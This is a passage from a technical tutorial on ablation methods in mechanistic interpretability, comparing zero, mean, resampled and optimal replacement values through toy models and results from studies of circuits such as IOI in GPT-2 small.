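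The English average removes information about the Hindi input, but it also supplies a signal for English, which is deliberate spoofing. The experiment is good evidence that these neurons help set the language, but poor evidence of how well a model would write Hindi if they supplied no information.

### One mean or many, and from how many prompts

A single mean over all token positions inserts the same vector at every position. This removes any positional information the component carries, even if that information is the same in every prompt. A separate mean for each position keeps this information, but only if each position plays the same role across prompts. If the tenth token is a name in one template and a verb in another, the mean at that position mixes the two and is typical of neither. A separate mean for each template and position avoids this mixing, and it also keeps information about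 the template's wording.

Prompts of different lengths need a rule for aligning their token positions. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared sums written as symbols, text and code, and counted positions backwards from the final token, which comes just before the answer. This aligns the final token, the most important position, exactly. Further back, an operator in one format may still line up with a number in another.

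The study computed its averages over sums that it did not use as test prompts. This precaution matters when the reference set is small. If a test prompt is one of seven in the average, a seventh of its own variation remains after the ablation.

Small sets also give noisy means. An average of $n$ independent activations has $1/n$ of their variance, so it typically misses the true mean by $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the root-mean-square distance of single activations from that mean. With one prompt, this is resample ablation. With seven, the average is off by 38% of $\sigma$, so it carries a fair amount of information about the particular names in those prompts. With 100, it is off by 10%. The error depends on the number of prompts behind each mean, and 100 prompts spread over 15 templates provide only about seven for each.

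### Where the average goes

Replacing a head's output changes what every later component reads. A researcher can instead replace a single connection, usually called an edge. If $r$ is the residual stream that a later head normally reads, $a(x)$ the earlier head's output and $m$ its mean, then the later head receives

$$r - a(x) + m,$$

while all other components still read $r$. This disturbs fewer paths. It can be narrower still, because a head uses its input in three ways: to decide what to look for (queries), to decide what other tokens can find (keys), and to supply the content that gets copied (values). A researcher can insert the average into just one of these.

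At the other extreme, a researcher can replace the whole residual stream at one position, as both Gemma studies did. This removes the token's embedding and the contributions of all earlier components at that position. Replacing their sum prevents inconsistencies among those components, but the new value can still be inconsistent with the rest of the prompt. Other positions may also have received the information in an earlier layer, or may hold a copy of it.

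The error-detection study shows how much the insertion position matters. It measured $d'$, which is zero when the model's approvals are unrelated to whether the answer is right. The intact model had a $d'$ of 1.17. Replacing the stream at the newline after the answer never changed $d'$ by more than 0.062. Replacing it at the last token of the answer reduced $d'$ to $-0.21$ at layer 22, but the effect was gone by layer 30. At layer 27, replacing only the answer token left a $d'$ of 0.82, and replacing both positions left 0.31. The newline therefore carried useful information, but replacing the stream there alone did not reveal it.

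Both studies also inserted averages at the start of the network, replacing the embeddings (initial vectors) of the answer's tokens. Every layer then processes an "average word" that doesn't match any word in the vocabulary. In the error-detection study, this reduced $d'$ to 0.09.

Some papers use "mean-ablate" for a different operation. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) replaces a head's attention weights with uniform ones, so that each token attends equally to itself and every earlier token. The head's output is then an average over the tokens of the current prompt. This average still varies from prompt to prompt and contains information about which tokens are present, but not about which of them the head would have attended to.

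Garg and Beck found that a small attention-only model handled corrupted number sequences about as well as before, even when they ablated all eight heads of a layer in this way. They conclude that the recovery doesn't depend on any particular group of heads within a layer. But the heads were still passing on information about the sequence, so the result shows only that the model can do without selective attention in any one layer. Replacing the heads' outputs with constants would be a stricter test.

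### How far these choices moved the IOI score

The classic demonstration that such details matter is from 2024 and uses GPT-2 small. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, described an ablation by six choices:

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' test of the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLP blocks, or neurons | Heads |
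| Component type | Nodes (whole outputs), edges, or entire paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Value | Zero, noise, mean or resampled | Mean over ABC prompts |
| Token positions | All, or only specified ones | Specified |
| Direction | Overwrite activations in a normal run, or restore normal ones in a run on an altered prompt | Overwrite |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside |

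One study compared seven earlier papers and found that no two made all six ablation choices the same way. It then varied those choices for the IOI circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported a faithfulness of 87%.

Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. The median was well over 100% with edges and specified token positions, the closest match to the circuit Wang and colleagues described. This test is stricter in principle because it also overwrites connections between circuit heads that the circuit doesn't list. If averaging only removed helpful information, a stricter test should give a lower score. Either some of the unlisted connections normally work against the right answer, or the averages themselves raised the score.

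Ablating at every token position, instead of only where the circuit permits it, consistently lowered the score. Using resampled values instead of means also lowered it, though the difference was not statistically significant for edges.

The score also rose steadily with the number of ABC prompts in the average. This may be the most informative result about mean-field disruption, because the number of prompts doesn't change the question the experiment is meant to answer. If everything downstream were affine, errors in a small average would move the mean logit difference up or down at random. The steady rise suggests that later layers respond nonlinearly to leftover traces of particular names.

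The score also depended on the order of averaging and division. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then divided the ablated model's average by the full model's. Miller and colleagues got much higher scores when they took the ratio for each prompt and then averaged the ratios. Suppose ablation lowers the logit difference from 6 to 4.5 on one prompt and raises it from 1 to 2 on another. The ratio of the averages is 93%, while the average of the ratios is 138%. A prompt on which the full model's logit difference is close to zero can dominate the average of the ratios, since a rise from 0.01 to 3 gives a ratio of 30,000%.

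Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and scores were higher when the first name of the pair was the repeated one. A circuit can therefore average near 100% while scoring far too high on some prompts and far too low on others. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

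Two other circuits were sensitive to the ablation method. One completes Python docstrings in a four-layer model, and edge ablation gave it much better scores with means than with resampled values. The other recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, in Pythia-2.8B. Mean-ablating the whole model gave about 33% accuracy, which is chance, while resampling the whole model gave 0% because the replacement prompt always named an athlete from a different sport.

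Much of this variation arises because different ablations keep and insert different information, so not all of it should be attributed to mean-field disruption. In the sports result, for example, the model gave a wrong answer because resampling inserted that answer, not because layers were broken.

### When the replacement value decides which circuit is correct

Miller and colleagues tested whether there is a true circuit that some ablations are better at finding. They used models whose true algorithm is known because a compiler called Tracr had translated a short program directly into each transformer's weights.

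Their main example, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the fraction of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. One edge runs from the input to the only attention head the program uses. The head needs only the positional encodings from this edge, and these are the same for every input.

Zero ablation destroys the position code, so the edge that carries it has to be in the circuit, but resample ablation replaces the code with an identical one from another input, so the edge can be left out. An earlier study scored three automatic circuit-finding methods against the zero-ablation circuit, although all three used resampling or an approximation to it. None recovered the circuit fully. When Miller and colleagues scored the methods against the resampling circuit instead, and ran all three on edges, every one recovered it perfectly.

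The same split can occur within mean ablation. A separate mean for each position would preserve the position code exactly, while one mean over all positions would erase it. The edge would be necessary only with the single mean, but a paper could call either method "mean ablation".

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They suggest zero ablation for someone who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever determines that a name should come next, and mean ablation for someone who takes that as given. This seems right, provided the mean comes from prompts that share the context, because a mean over general text would also remove most of the information that a name should come next.

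More recent work has begun to include the choice of ablation in its definitions. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) evaluates a circuit only under a stated setting that specifies what to replace outside the circuit and where the replacement values come from.

### A worked choice for an IOI-style experiment

Suppose a researcher suspects that one head in GPT-2 small passes on which name has appeared twice. ABC prompts are a sensible reference set because they keep the template and still contain names, but no name repeats. For a head like the imaginary one above, the ABC average $(0, 0, 1)$ is also an output that the head produces on some prompts, whereas the balanced IOI average $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$ is not.

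The drawback of the ABC average is that it removes both the fact that a name repeats and the identity of that name. A second run with the balanced IOI average helps to separate the two. If the damage nearly disappears, later layers were probably using only the fact that a name repeated. If the damage remains, the result is harder to interpret, because the half-and-half signal may be causing some of it.

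Every name should be a single token so that positions line up within a template, and each position in each template should have its own mean. With 400 prompts per template, each mean would typically be off by 5% of $\sigma$. Fifteen templates would need 6,000 short prompts, which take very little compute for a model of this size. None of these prompts should appear in the test set.

The head can only signal the repetition once it has happened, so it makes sense to start by replacing its output with the average at the second mention of the repeated name. If the score falls, the researcher can then insert the average only into the connection to the later head that supposedly uses the information. A similar fall would be evidence that the later head does use it. A much smaller fall would mean that most of the original drop came through other components, which may have needed the information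 or may just have been disrupted by the average.

It is safer to average the logit differences before taking a ratio, and to report the spread, with separate figures for prompts that repeat the first name and prompts that repeat the second. The code should also include a check that it replaces the head's output and not, say, its attention weights. The methods section can then describe the ablation in one sentence: "On unaltered IOI prompts, we replace one head's output at the second mention of the repeated name with its mean at that position over 400 held-out ABC prompts from the same template."

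## Comparing mean ablation with other replacement values

A researcher can repeat a mean ablation with other replacement values to see whether the damage changes. Mechanistic Validity gives a decision rule for comparing mean, zero and resample ablation. If all three do comparable damage, the researcher can rule out the mean-field confound. If mean ablation does a lot of damage and zero ablation does little, the damage may come from the inserted average rather than the loss of the component's computation.

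The reasoning is sensible. Damage from lost information should be about the same whatever replaces the activation, whereas damage caused by the mean itself should disappear with a different replacement. But zeros and activations taken from other inputs can have side effects too, and the rule doesn't define "comparable". Mechanistic Validity also calls for all three methods in one place and at least two in another, so a researcher could meet the weaker standard with mean and zero ablation alone, which is probably the least useful pair.

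### Testing the rule on toy components

The rule gives the right answer for the earlier component, whose output of 0 or 2 the model never uses. Mean ablation causes a 2-logit drop because it sets the output near 1, the only range in which a later neuron responds, while zero and resample ablation cause no drop.

Suppose instead that the component outputs $-1$ or $+1$ and the later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - |a|)$, so that it responds near 0. The model gives the same output as before on every prompt, because the constant 1 has moved from the component to a later bias. But the mean is now 0, so mean and zero ablation insert the same value, and both lower the correct logit by 2. A researcher who ran only those two would see them agree and conclude that the component matters. Resampling inserts $-1$ or $+1$ and shows no effect.

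The same change can be made in any network by subtracting a constant $c$ from a component's output and adding it back wherever later layers read that output. The intact model behaves as before, and so do mean and resample ablation, but zero ablation now has the effect that replacing the output with $c$ had before the change. In GPT-2, each attention head has a bias that adds the same vector to the head's output on every prompt. Moving that vector into the bias of the whole attention layer would not change the model's predictions, but it would change what zero ablation of the head removes. Whether zero ablation agrees with mean ablation therefore depends partly on where the network stores its constants.

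Suppose next that the model does use the component for the task. The component outputs $+1$ when the right name is "Mary" and $-1$ when it is "John", equally often, and this signal alone gives the model a logit difference of 2 in favour of the right name. Mean and zero ablation reduce the difference to 0 on every prompt. Resampling leaves it at 2 on half of the prompts and changes it to $-2$ on the other half, so it also averages 0. All three methods therefore lower the average by 2, correctly indicating that the model uses the component.

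But a component can pass without carrying any information needed for the task. Suppose $a$ is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability, a second component $b$ always has the same value as $a$, and the model subtracts $2|a - b|$ from the correct logit. This penalty is zero on real prompts. Replacing $a$ with 0, its mean, makes the penalty 2 on every prompt. Resampling $a$ makes it 0 on half of the prompts and 4 on the rest. All three methods therefore lower the correct logit by 2 on average, but only because $a$ no longer always matches $b$. Setting both components to 0, or taking both from the same other prompt, leaves the logit unchanged.

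Replacing this component with a value between $-1$ and $+1$ cannot distinguish it from the useful one. Over that range the penalty equals $2 - 2ab$, so the score changes with $a$ exactly as it would if the sign of $a$ gave the answer. The difference shows only when the two components are replaced together.

The rule can also falsely indicate mean-field disruption. Suppose a component outputs 1 or 3 depending on the right name, again worth 2 logits, and a backup head takes over whenever this output falls below 0.5. Zero ablation switches the backup on and does no damage. Mean ablation sets the output to 2, which leaves the backup off and loses the 2 logits. Under the rule, large damage from mean ablation and none from zero ablation would suggest mean-field disruption, but here zero ablation gave the misleading result.

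| Toy component | Mean | Zero | Resample | Real cause of the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs 0 or 2, unused; a later neuron responds near 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Disruption |
| Outputs $-1$ or $+1$, unused; a later neuron responds near 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Disruption |
| Outputs $-1$ or $+1$; the sign gives the answer | 2 | 2 | 2 | Lost information |
| Outputs $-1$ or $+1$; must match a second component | 2 | 2 | 2 | Disruption |
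| Outputs 1 or 3, which gives the answer; a backup responds to 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Lost information |

The numbers are decreases in the average score, in logits. Mean and zero ablation alone can't distinguish the unused component that outputs 0 or 2 from the useful one with a backup. Resampling can, and it also distinguishes the unused $-1$ or $+1$ component from the useful one. The rule therefore relies mostly on resampling, which still misses the mismatch.

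### Why the choice of score matters

Ablating the useful component with outputs $-1$ and $+1$ lowered the logit difference by an average of 2 under all three methods. The three methods no longer agree if the researcher measures log loss instead, which for a choice between two names is $\ln(1 + e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the logit difference. The intact model has $z = 2$ and a loss of 0.13. Mean and zero ablation set $z$ to 0, which raises the loss by 0.57 to 0.69. Resampling gives a loss of 0.13 on half of the prompts and 2.13 on the other half, an average rise of 1.00.

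The gap comes from the score, not from disrupted layers, as it did with accuracy in the earlier affine example. Log loss penalises confident errors heavily, and resampling makes the model confidently wrong half the time. Under the rule, 0.57 and 1.00 might well count as a disagreement.

Log loss does allow a one-sided check, though. It is a convex function of the logits, so the loss at the average logits is never more than the average loss. In an affine network, mean ablation gives the average of the resampled logits, so its loss should be no higher than that of resampling, provided both use the same reference inputs. If mean ablation gives the higher loss, at least one later step must respond nonlinearly to the average, possibly just the final rescaling of the residual stream. A higher loss under resampling would be expected even in an affine network, so it is not evidence of nonlinearity.

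"Resampling" also covers two different procedures. One takes an activation from a random prompt in the reference set, and the other takes it from a paired prompt chosen to have a different answer. In the toy model, the paired version always inserts a value with the opposite sign, which lowers the logit difference by 4 instead of 2 and raises the loss by 2.00.

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) illustrates the contrast. It describes a method that fine-tunes a model until a behaviour runs through a small circuit. As a check, Senthil Kumar replaced the activations on every connection with those from a paired prompt. On subject–verb agreement, the paired prompts changed the noun's number and so favoured the wrong verb, which pushed accuracy across eight models down to between 0.15 and 0.375, well below the 0.50 expected by chance. On IOI, the paired prompts introduced a third name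 and favoured neither candidate, and accuracy was between 0.485 and 0.555. Comparing mean ablation with the agreement version would therefore mean comparing missing information with wrong information.

### When the mean is close to zero

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) applies zero and mean ablation to seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. It uses BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other is not, and a model gets the pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

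For each phenomenon, they used half of the pairs to find the 1% of units in the residual stream (single coordinates of the stream after a given layer) whose activation size best distinguished the two kinds of sentence. They then ablated those units and measured accuracy on the other half of the pairs. The average falls in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Ablation | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
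|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| Mean | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

Zero and mean ablation did similar damage to the model when applied to the selected units, but comparing them only on those units misses how they differ on random ones. Damage from ablating random units more than tripled under mean ablation, so the gap between selected and random units shrank by about two thirds. Most of the 7.88 points could be damage that ablating almost any 1% of units would have caused.

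The results for individual models partly explain the agreement. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, the damage from the two ablations correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 across phenomena. The inserted mean in those models was on the order of 0.0001 or smaller, so the two ablations were nearly identical. The correlation was lower in Gemma, at 0.766, and lowest in GPT-2 XL, at 0.541, where the mean was often clearly different from zero.

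A rough calculation suggests that the result was much worse in Gemma and GPT-2 XL than the averages show. If the other five models lost the same accuracy under both ablations, as one would expect, the loss from ablating random units must have risen by about 14.5 points on average in these two models to produce the overall increase. Ablating the selected units would have lowered their accuracy by about 13.5 points on average. In these two models, units chosen for their response to grammar may therefore have mattered no more under mean ablation than units chosen at random.

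The way Kryvosheieva and colleagues computed the mean may be partly to blame. They set every ablated unit to a single number, the average over all units in all layers at the last token of the grammatical sentences. A unit normally near 5 and a unit normally near $-5$ would therefore get the same value. Unlike the usual mean ablation, this doesn't preserve each unit's constant part.

Before treating agreement between mean ablation and zero ablation as evidence, a researcher can compare $|m|$, the length of the mean, with $\sigma$, the typical distance of real activations from the mean. If $|m|$ is a hundredth of $\sigma$, the two ablations insert almost the same value, so agreement is nearly guaranteed and is not evidence about disruption. Agreement is informative when $|m|$ and $\sigma$ are similar in size, because the inserted values are then clearly different.

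This matters for results such as those in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), which ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Performance on GSM8K fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, and performance on arithmetic fell by 60.2% and 55.4%. The differences between zero and mean ablation are within the spread across four random subsamples of the data. Ablating five random heads lowered performance by 6.0% on GSM8K and by almost nothing on arithmetic, so the damage clearly depends on the choice of heads. How much the agreement between zero and mean ablation adds, if anything, depends on how far those heads' means are from zero.

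In an older proposal, Pochinkov and colleagues looked for a better constant than either. They fixed a neuron at its most common value, which they called peak ablation. They assumed that ablation does damage in two ways, much like deletion and spoofing. Any constant removes the information the neuron was supplying, and a constant far from the neuron's usual value also adds noise.

In one test, replacing the activations of half of Mistral 7B's attention neurons with their peak or mean values left next-token accuracy at about 50%, while replacing them with zeros left it at 48.0%. In a vision transformer, the three replacements gave nearly the same results.

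Resampling was far worse in Mistral, with accuracies of 18% to 27%. The replacement activations came from random characters, random tokens or generated text, so half of the neurons had activations from one text and half from another. Resampling avoids unusual values in the component it replaces, but combining those values with activations from a different text can still put the whole network in an unusual state.

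Mean ablation could do worse than resampling when most neurons were ablated. With 90% of the attention neurons in RoBERTa ablated, mean ablation gave a loss of 13.3, while resampling from random tokens gave 11.3. The mean and the resampled values came from different inputs, so the convexity argument doesn't strictly apply, but the result suggests a nonlinear response to the averages. Both losses are higher than the loss of about 10.8 that a uniform guess over RoBERTa's vocabulary would give, so the model was assigning high probability to wrong tokens with either method.

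### The case for each value

Park and colleagues make a reasonable case for zero ablation. They wanted to know how a reasoning model's benchmark scores change when a group of heads stops contributing altogether. Zero ablation avoids the need for a reference set of matched prompts to average over, which is hard to find because worked solutions to maths problems vary in length, content and stage of reasoning.

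They also piloted mean ablation on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using a separate mean for each position. They ablated either five heads from the model's reasoning circuit or five heads from the base model's circuit. Ablating either group lowered the score on AMC, a set of competition problems, from about 60 to about 50. Because mean ablation barely separated the groups, they chose zero ablation instead.

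That last step is questionable. The two groups may matter equally, or the averages may disrupt the model equally in both cases, and neither possibility is a good reason to switch to a method that finds a difference. Zeroing also didn't separate the groups consistently. In the main experiment on the same model, zeroing reasoning heads lowered the AMC score from 66.2 to 59.0, while zeroing base-model heads lowered it further, to 53.0. On AIME 2025, a harder competition, zeroing reasoning heads had the larger effect, lowering the score from 26.6 to 16.6, compared with 23.3 for base-model heads.

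Zeroing heads from a circuit for trivia questions reduced the scores on all four benchmarks to 0.00, which looks more like a broken model than the loss of one skill. In the 7B version of the model, zeroing reasoning heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0 to 53.3. Park and colleagues interpret a large drop only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal, which is about as much as zero ablation can support.

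Zeros also have the practical advantage of being the same for every task. With mean ablation, a researcher comparing an ablation's damage across tasks has to decide which task's average to insert. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used zeros for its main experiments on necessity and specificity, then repeated them with averages over the target task's corrupted inputs as a check.

Mean ablation is most attractive for narrow tasks such as IOI, where matched prompts exist and their average can keep what they share. It also adds no sampling noise. In the toy model, it gives a logit difference of exactly 0 every time. Resampling gives 2 or $-2$ at random, so an estimate of the average difference from 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.2.

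*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which looks for backup heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, reduced this noise by drawing one replacement per head and reusing it in every condition compared. It also included Gaussian replacement, which draws each coordinate at random with the right mean and variance but does not preserve how coordinates vary together. Comparing this with resampling could therefore show whether later layers are affected by unusual combinations of coordinate values within a head's output.

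A ranking based on ablating heads one at a time scored 0.691 with resampled values and 0.699 with Gaussian ones, a gap smaller than the uncertainty. The same ranking scored 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with means, so the choice between zeros and means mattered much more. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that its own ranking, which also ablates heads in combination, stayed stable under all four types of replacement value.

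*Causal scrubbing* argues for resampling by considering which claim an ablation should test. If the claim were that a model never uses a module's output, it would be fair to replace the output with enormous numbers, which would almost certainly break the model. A more useful claim is that the model's behaviour may depend on what the module's outputs are generally like, but not on which input produced them. Resampling tests this directly because, across many prompts, the inserted activations have the same distribution as the originals but no connection to the right answer.

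The full method tests a hypothesis about a whole computation. Suppose a model receives three numbers, and the hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D checks whether either condition holds. On the input $(5, 6, 7)$, the researcher should be able to replace A's output with its output on $(8, 0, 4)$, because the first number is above 3 in both. The algorithm makes random swaps like this throughout the network. Any part that is irrelevant under the hypothesis gets an activation from a randomly chosen input. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well as it did before the swaps.

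For any given part of the network, all the irrelevant inputs come from the same random prompt, which helps avoid mismatches between them. In the toy model with two matching components, this would remove the false alarm, as long as the hypothesis treats both components as irrelevant and both feed the same later part.

*Mechanistic Validity* calls a successful causal scrubbing result the strongest single piece of evidence against confounds, and says the method controls for all of them at once. A success is strong evidence, because performance survived many random swaps that the hypothesis allowed, though *Causal scrubbing* acknowledges that its test can't rule out every incorrect hypothesis. A failure is harder to interpret, because the activations that matter under the hypothesis and the ones that don't come from different prompts. A mismatch between them can lower performance even if the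 hypothesis is right about what information the task uses.

### Tests that replace most of the model

The choice of replacement value matters more when only a small circuit remains intact. Senthil Kumar searched for circuits by repeatedly cutting the least important connections and training a small adapter to restore the original model's predictions. Senthil Kumar replaced the activation on each cut connection with one from a paired prompt rather than with zeros, because zeros could make a connection look important just by putting the network in an unfamiliar state.

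One task was to complete a Python docstring with the right argument name out of four. The final circuits for the three models below scored 0.97 to 1.00 with paired activations, though they were not exactly the same size as the circuits that Senthil Kumar tested with means:

| Model | Connections kept | Share of all connections | Accuracy with means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 64 of 3,537 | 1.8% | 0.00 |
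| Llama-3.2-3B | 512 of 20,329 | 2.5% | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 of 8,993 | 5.7% | 0.92 |

The score of 0.00 is below the 0.25 expected from random guessing among the four names. With the averages in place, some wrong name consistently scored higher than the right one. This could be disruption, or the remaining circuit's default behavior when it lacks the necessary information.

The adapter may also explain part of the sensitivity, because it was trained with paired activations in the cut connections and never with means. It can't explain all of it, because circuits from unmodified models were similarly sensitive when they cut a comparable share of connections. Most of the circuits from unmodified models that survived other replacement values kept the bulk of the network. These results are consistent with disruption accumulating as means replace more activations, but the table has too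 few circuits, only three, to establish this.

Zeros can make a sufficiency test misleading in the other direction. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) studied how models adapt to languages with little training data, and repeated its mean-ablation tests with zeros. In Llama-1B, one comparison group of heads, labelled "near-zero", kept 43.9% of the full model's accuracy with all other heads zeroed. Yet zeroing that group alone lowered accuracy by only 3.8%, so the model could do the task almost as well without it. The study suggests that the group's high score may reflect redundancy among heads, or that zeroing the others removed interference.

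A model can still make the same prediction with almost everything at one token position set to zero, at least if the rest of the prompt stays intact. *Through the Looking Glass* looked for the smallest set of neurons and attention channels that could produce a given next token in a model the size of GPT-2 small. Eight were enough, with all others at that position set to zero. Eight chosen at random never produced the right token in 115 predictions. This comparison makes the result fairly convincing, because general robustness to zeros would have helped the random sets too.

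Finding different circuits when searching once with each replacement value does not necessarily mean that the values expose different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task (after "A B C D … A B C", the model should predict "D"). They kept the task fixed and varied how common the tokens were in the training data, running three searches per model for each of five conditions.

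The circuits for different frequency ranges had different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. But connections that appeared only in the circuits for one range also helped with the others, and a core of connections common to most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. Even repeated searches under the same condition gave different circuits that did the same job.

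Before attributing a difference between circuits to the replacement value, it makes sense to repeat the search with the same value and see how much the circuit changes anyway. The researcher can then test each circuit under every replacement value. These tests should keep only the connections that the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all outgoing connections of every component in the circuit raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, which could easily hide a difference between zeros, means and resampled values.

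### Interpreting the pattern

The table below assumes that the researcher measures the average logit difference, draws the mean and the resampled activations from the same inputs, and resamples from random prompts rather than paired ones. It also assumes that $|m|$ is not tiny compared with $\sigma$, since otherwise the zero column adds no information. An effect marked "small" should be small on most individual prompts as well as on average, because gains on some prompts can cancel losses on others.

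| Damage under mean | Under zero | Under resample | What the researcher may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | Small | Later layers probably react badly to the average. The result is no evidence that the task uses the component's information. |
| Large | Large | Small | The task doesn't seem to need this component's information about the particular prompt. Both constants may disrupt later layers, or zero may remove a constant that they need. |
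| Large | Small | Large | The task may well use the component's information, with zero activating a backup. Mean-field disruption is not the obvious explanation. |
| Large | Large | Large | The damage doesn't depend on a peculiarity of the average. Lost information is likely, but a mismatch with other components can look the same. |
| Small | Large | Small | The model needs the component's constant output, but apparently not its variation between prompts. |
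| Small | Small or large | Large | Wrong information does more harm than missing information. The model may have another source for the answer, which a wrong signal can override. |
| Small | Small | Small | The model can do the task without this component's information. The component may still contribute when it is intact, if others can take over. |

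## Estimating how much of the effect is lost information

Running several kinds of ablation can show that the damage depends on the inserted value, but not how much of the damage a better value would have avoided. Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation in 2024 to try to measure this. The method searches for the constant that harms the model's predictions least, and attributes only the remaining harm to the loss of the component's information.

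### The best the model could do without a component

Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done on the task without this component. They judge performance by how closely the ablated model's predictions match the full model's, using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Only the component's value may change, so the rest of the model cannot be retrained.

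Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement carries no information about the current prompt, meaning that the inserted value $A$, which may be random, is statistically independent of the input $X$. Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling from random prompts all qualify. Resampling from a paired prompt doesn't, because the two prompts share most of their words. A separate mean for each template doesn't strictly qualify either, because it depends on which template the prompt came from. Even a separate mean for each position can leak a little information, because IOI prompts differ in length and the mean at a late position might come from only a few long prompts and identify them. Li and Janson therefore pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

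Every total ablation of a component deletes all the information it carried about the current prompt. If one total ablation does more damage than another to the same component, lost information can't explain the difference. The extra damage must come from spoofing, in which the inserted value gives later components misleading input.

Li and Janson illustrate the difference between deletion and spoofing with a classifier that relies on one component to tell two inputs apart and is certain of its answer on each. If the classifier handled the loss of this component sensibly, it would give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a KL divergence of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If a researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong answer and the divergence is infinite.

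In symbols, the gap for a constant $a$ and the best constant $a^*$ are

$$\Delta(a) = \mathbb{E}_X\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{M}(X)\,\|\,\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X,a)\big)\Big], \qquad a^* = \arg\min_a \Delta(a),$$

and the optimal gap is $\Delta_{\text{opt}} = \Delta(a^*)$. No total ablation has a smaller gap, and the proof is short. Suppose an ablation inserts a random value $A$. Because $A$ is independent of the prompt, the expected loss when $A$ happens to equal $a$ is just $\Delta(a)$. Each of these losses is at least $\Delta(a^*)$, so their average is too:

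$$\mathbb{E}_A[\Delta(A)] \ge \Delta(a^*) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}.$$

Zero and mean ablation are the special cases in which $A$ never varies. The proof doesn't assume that the network is linear. It also justifies splitting the mean-ablation gap in two:

$$\Delta_{\text{mean}} = \Delta_{\text{opt}} + (\Delta_{\text{mean}} - \Delta_{\text{opt}}).$$

The first term estimates the lost information. The bracketed term is the excess, which Li and Janson attribute entirely to spoofing, because the best constant avoids this damage without giving the model any more information about the prompt.

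### Fitting the constant

There is no general formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson find it by gradient descent. They start with the constant set to the component's mean over the task prompts. For each small batch, they run the ablated model, compute how far its predictions are from the full model's, and adjust the constant slightly to reduce the difference. The model's weights stay fixed.

For single components, they fitted a separate constant at each position, with one shared constant for all positions past the length of the shortest prompt. They didn't replace activations at the padding token that starts each prompt, since those are the same on every input. For an attention head, they fitted the constant at a point before the head writes to the residual stream, so the constant can't point in a direction the head could never write.

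The proof applies to the true minimum, but gradient descent may stop at a worse constant. Apart from sampling error, the fitted gap is therefore an upper bound on the optimal gap, and the measured excess is a lower bound on the true excess.

### What it showed in GPT-2 small

Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks on IOI prompts. They compared the usual methods with counterfactual patching, which replaces a component's activation with its activation on the same sentence with different names. They think this probably gives the best estimate of lost information among the earlier methods, because the two sentences share most of their words and the inserted activation therefore conflicts less with other components.

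| Replacement | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

By this measure, spoofing accounts for about two thirds of the mean-ablation gap for the median component. Mean ablation still distorts less than the common alternatives, for which the corresponding figures are 82% (resampling) and 89% (zero ablation). Mean ablation and resampling rank components about equally well, so the advantage of mean ablation over resampling is its smaller gap.

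The average optimal gap is only 9% of the average mean-ablation gap. The excess makes up the other 91%, so the two-thirds figure does not apply to the average gap. Components with large mean-ablation gaps must therefore tend to have especially large excesses, which is a problem for anyone who uses mean ablation to identify the most important components.

The 88.9% rank correlation shows that counterfactual patching and the optimal constant order components similarly, but it doesn't show that either method isolates lost information. On average, counterfactual patching does more than eight times as much damage as the optimal constant. Some components probably pass on the names themselves, in which case patching them makes the model favour a wrong name.

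The excess was also large when Li and Janson searched for the best circuits under each method and ablated everything outside them. With 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections kept, circuits with optimal constants had a gap 62% lower than those with means and 88% lower than those with resampled values. The optimal constants did better even though each component had the same constant at every position, while the means varied by position.

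### When the mean is the best constant

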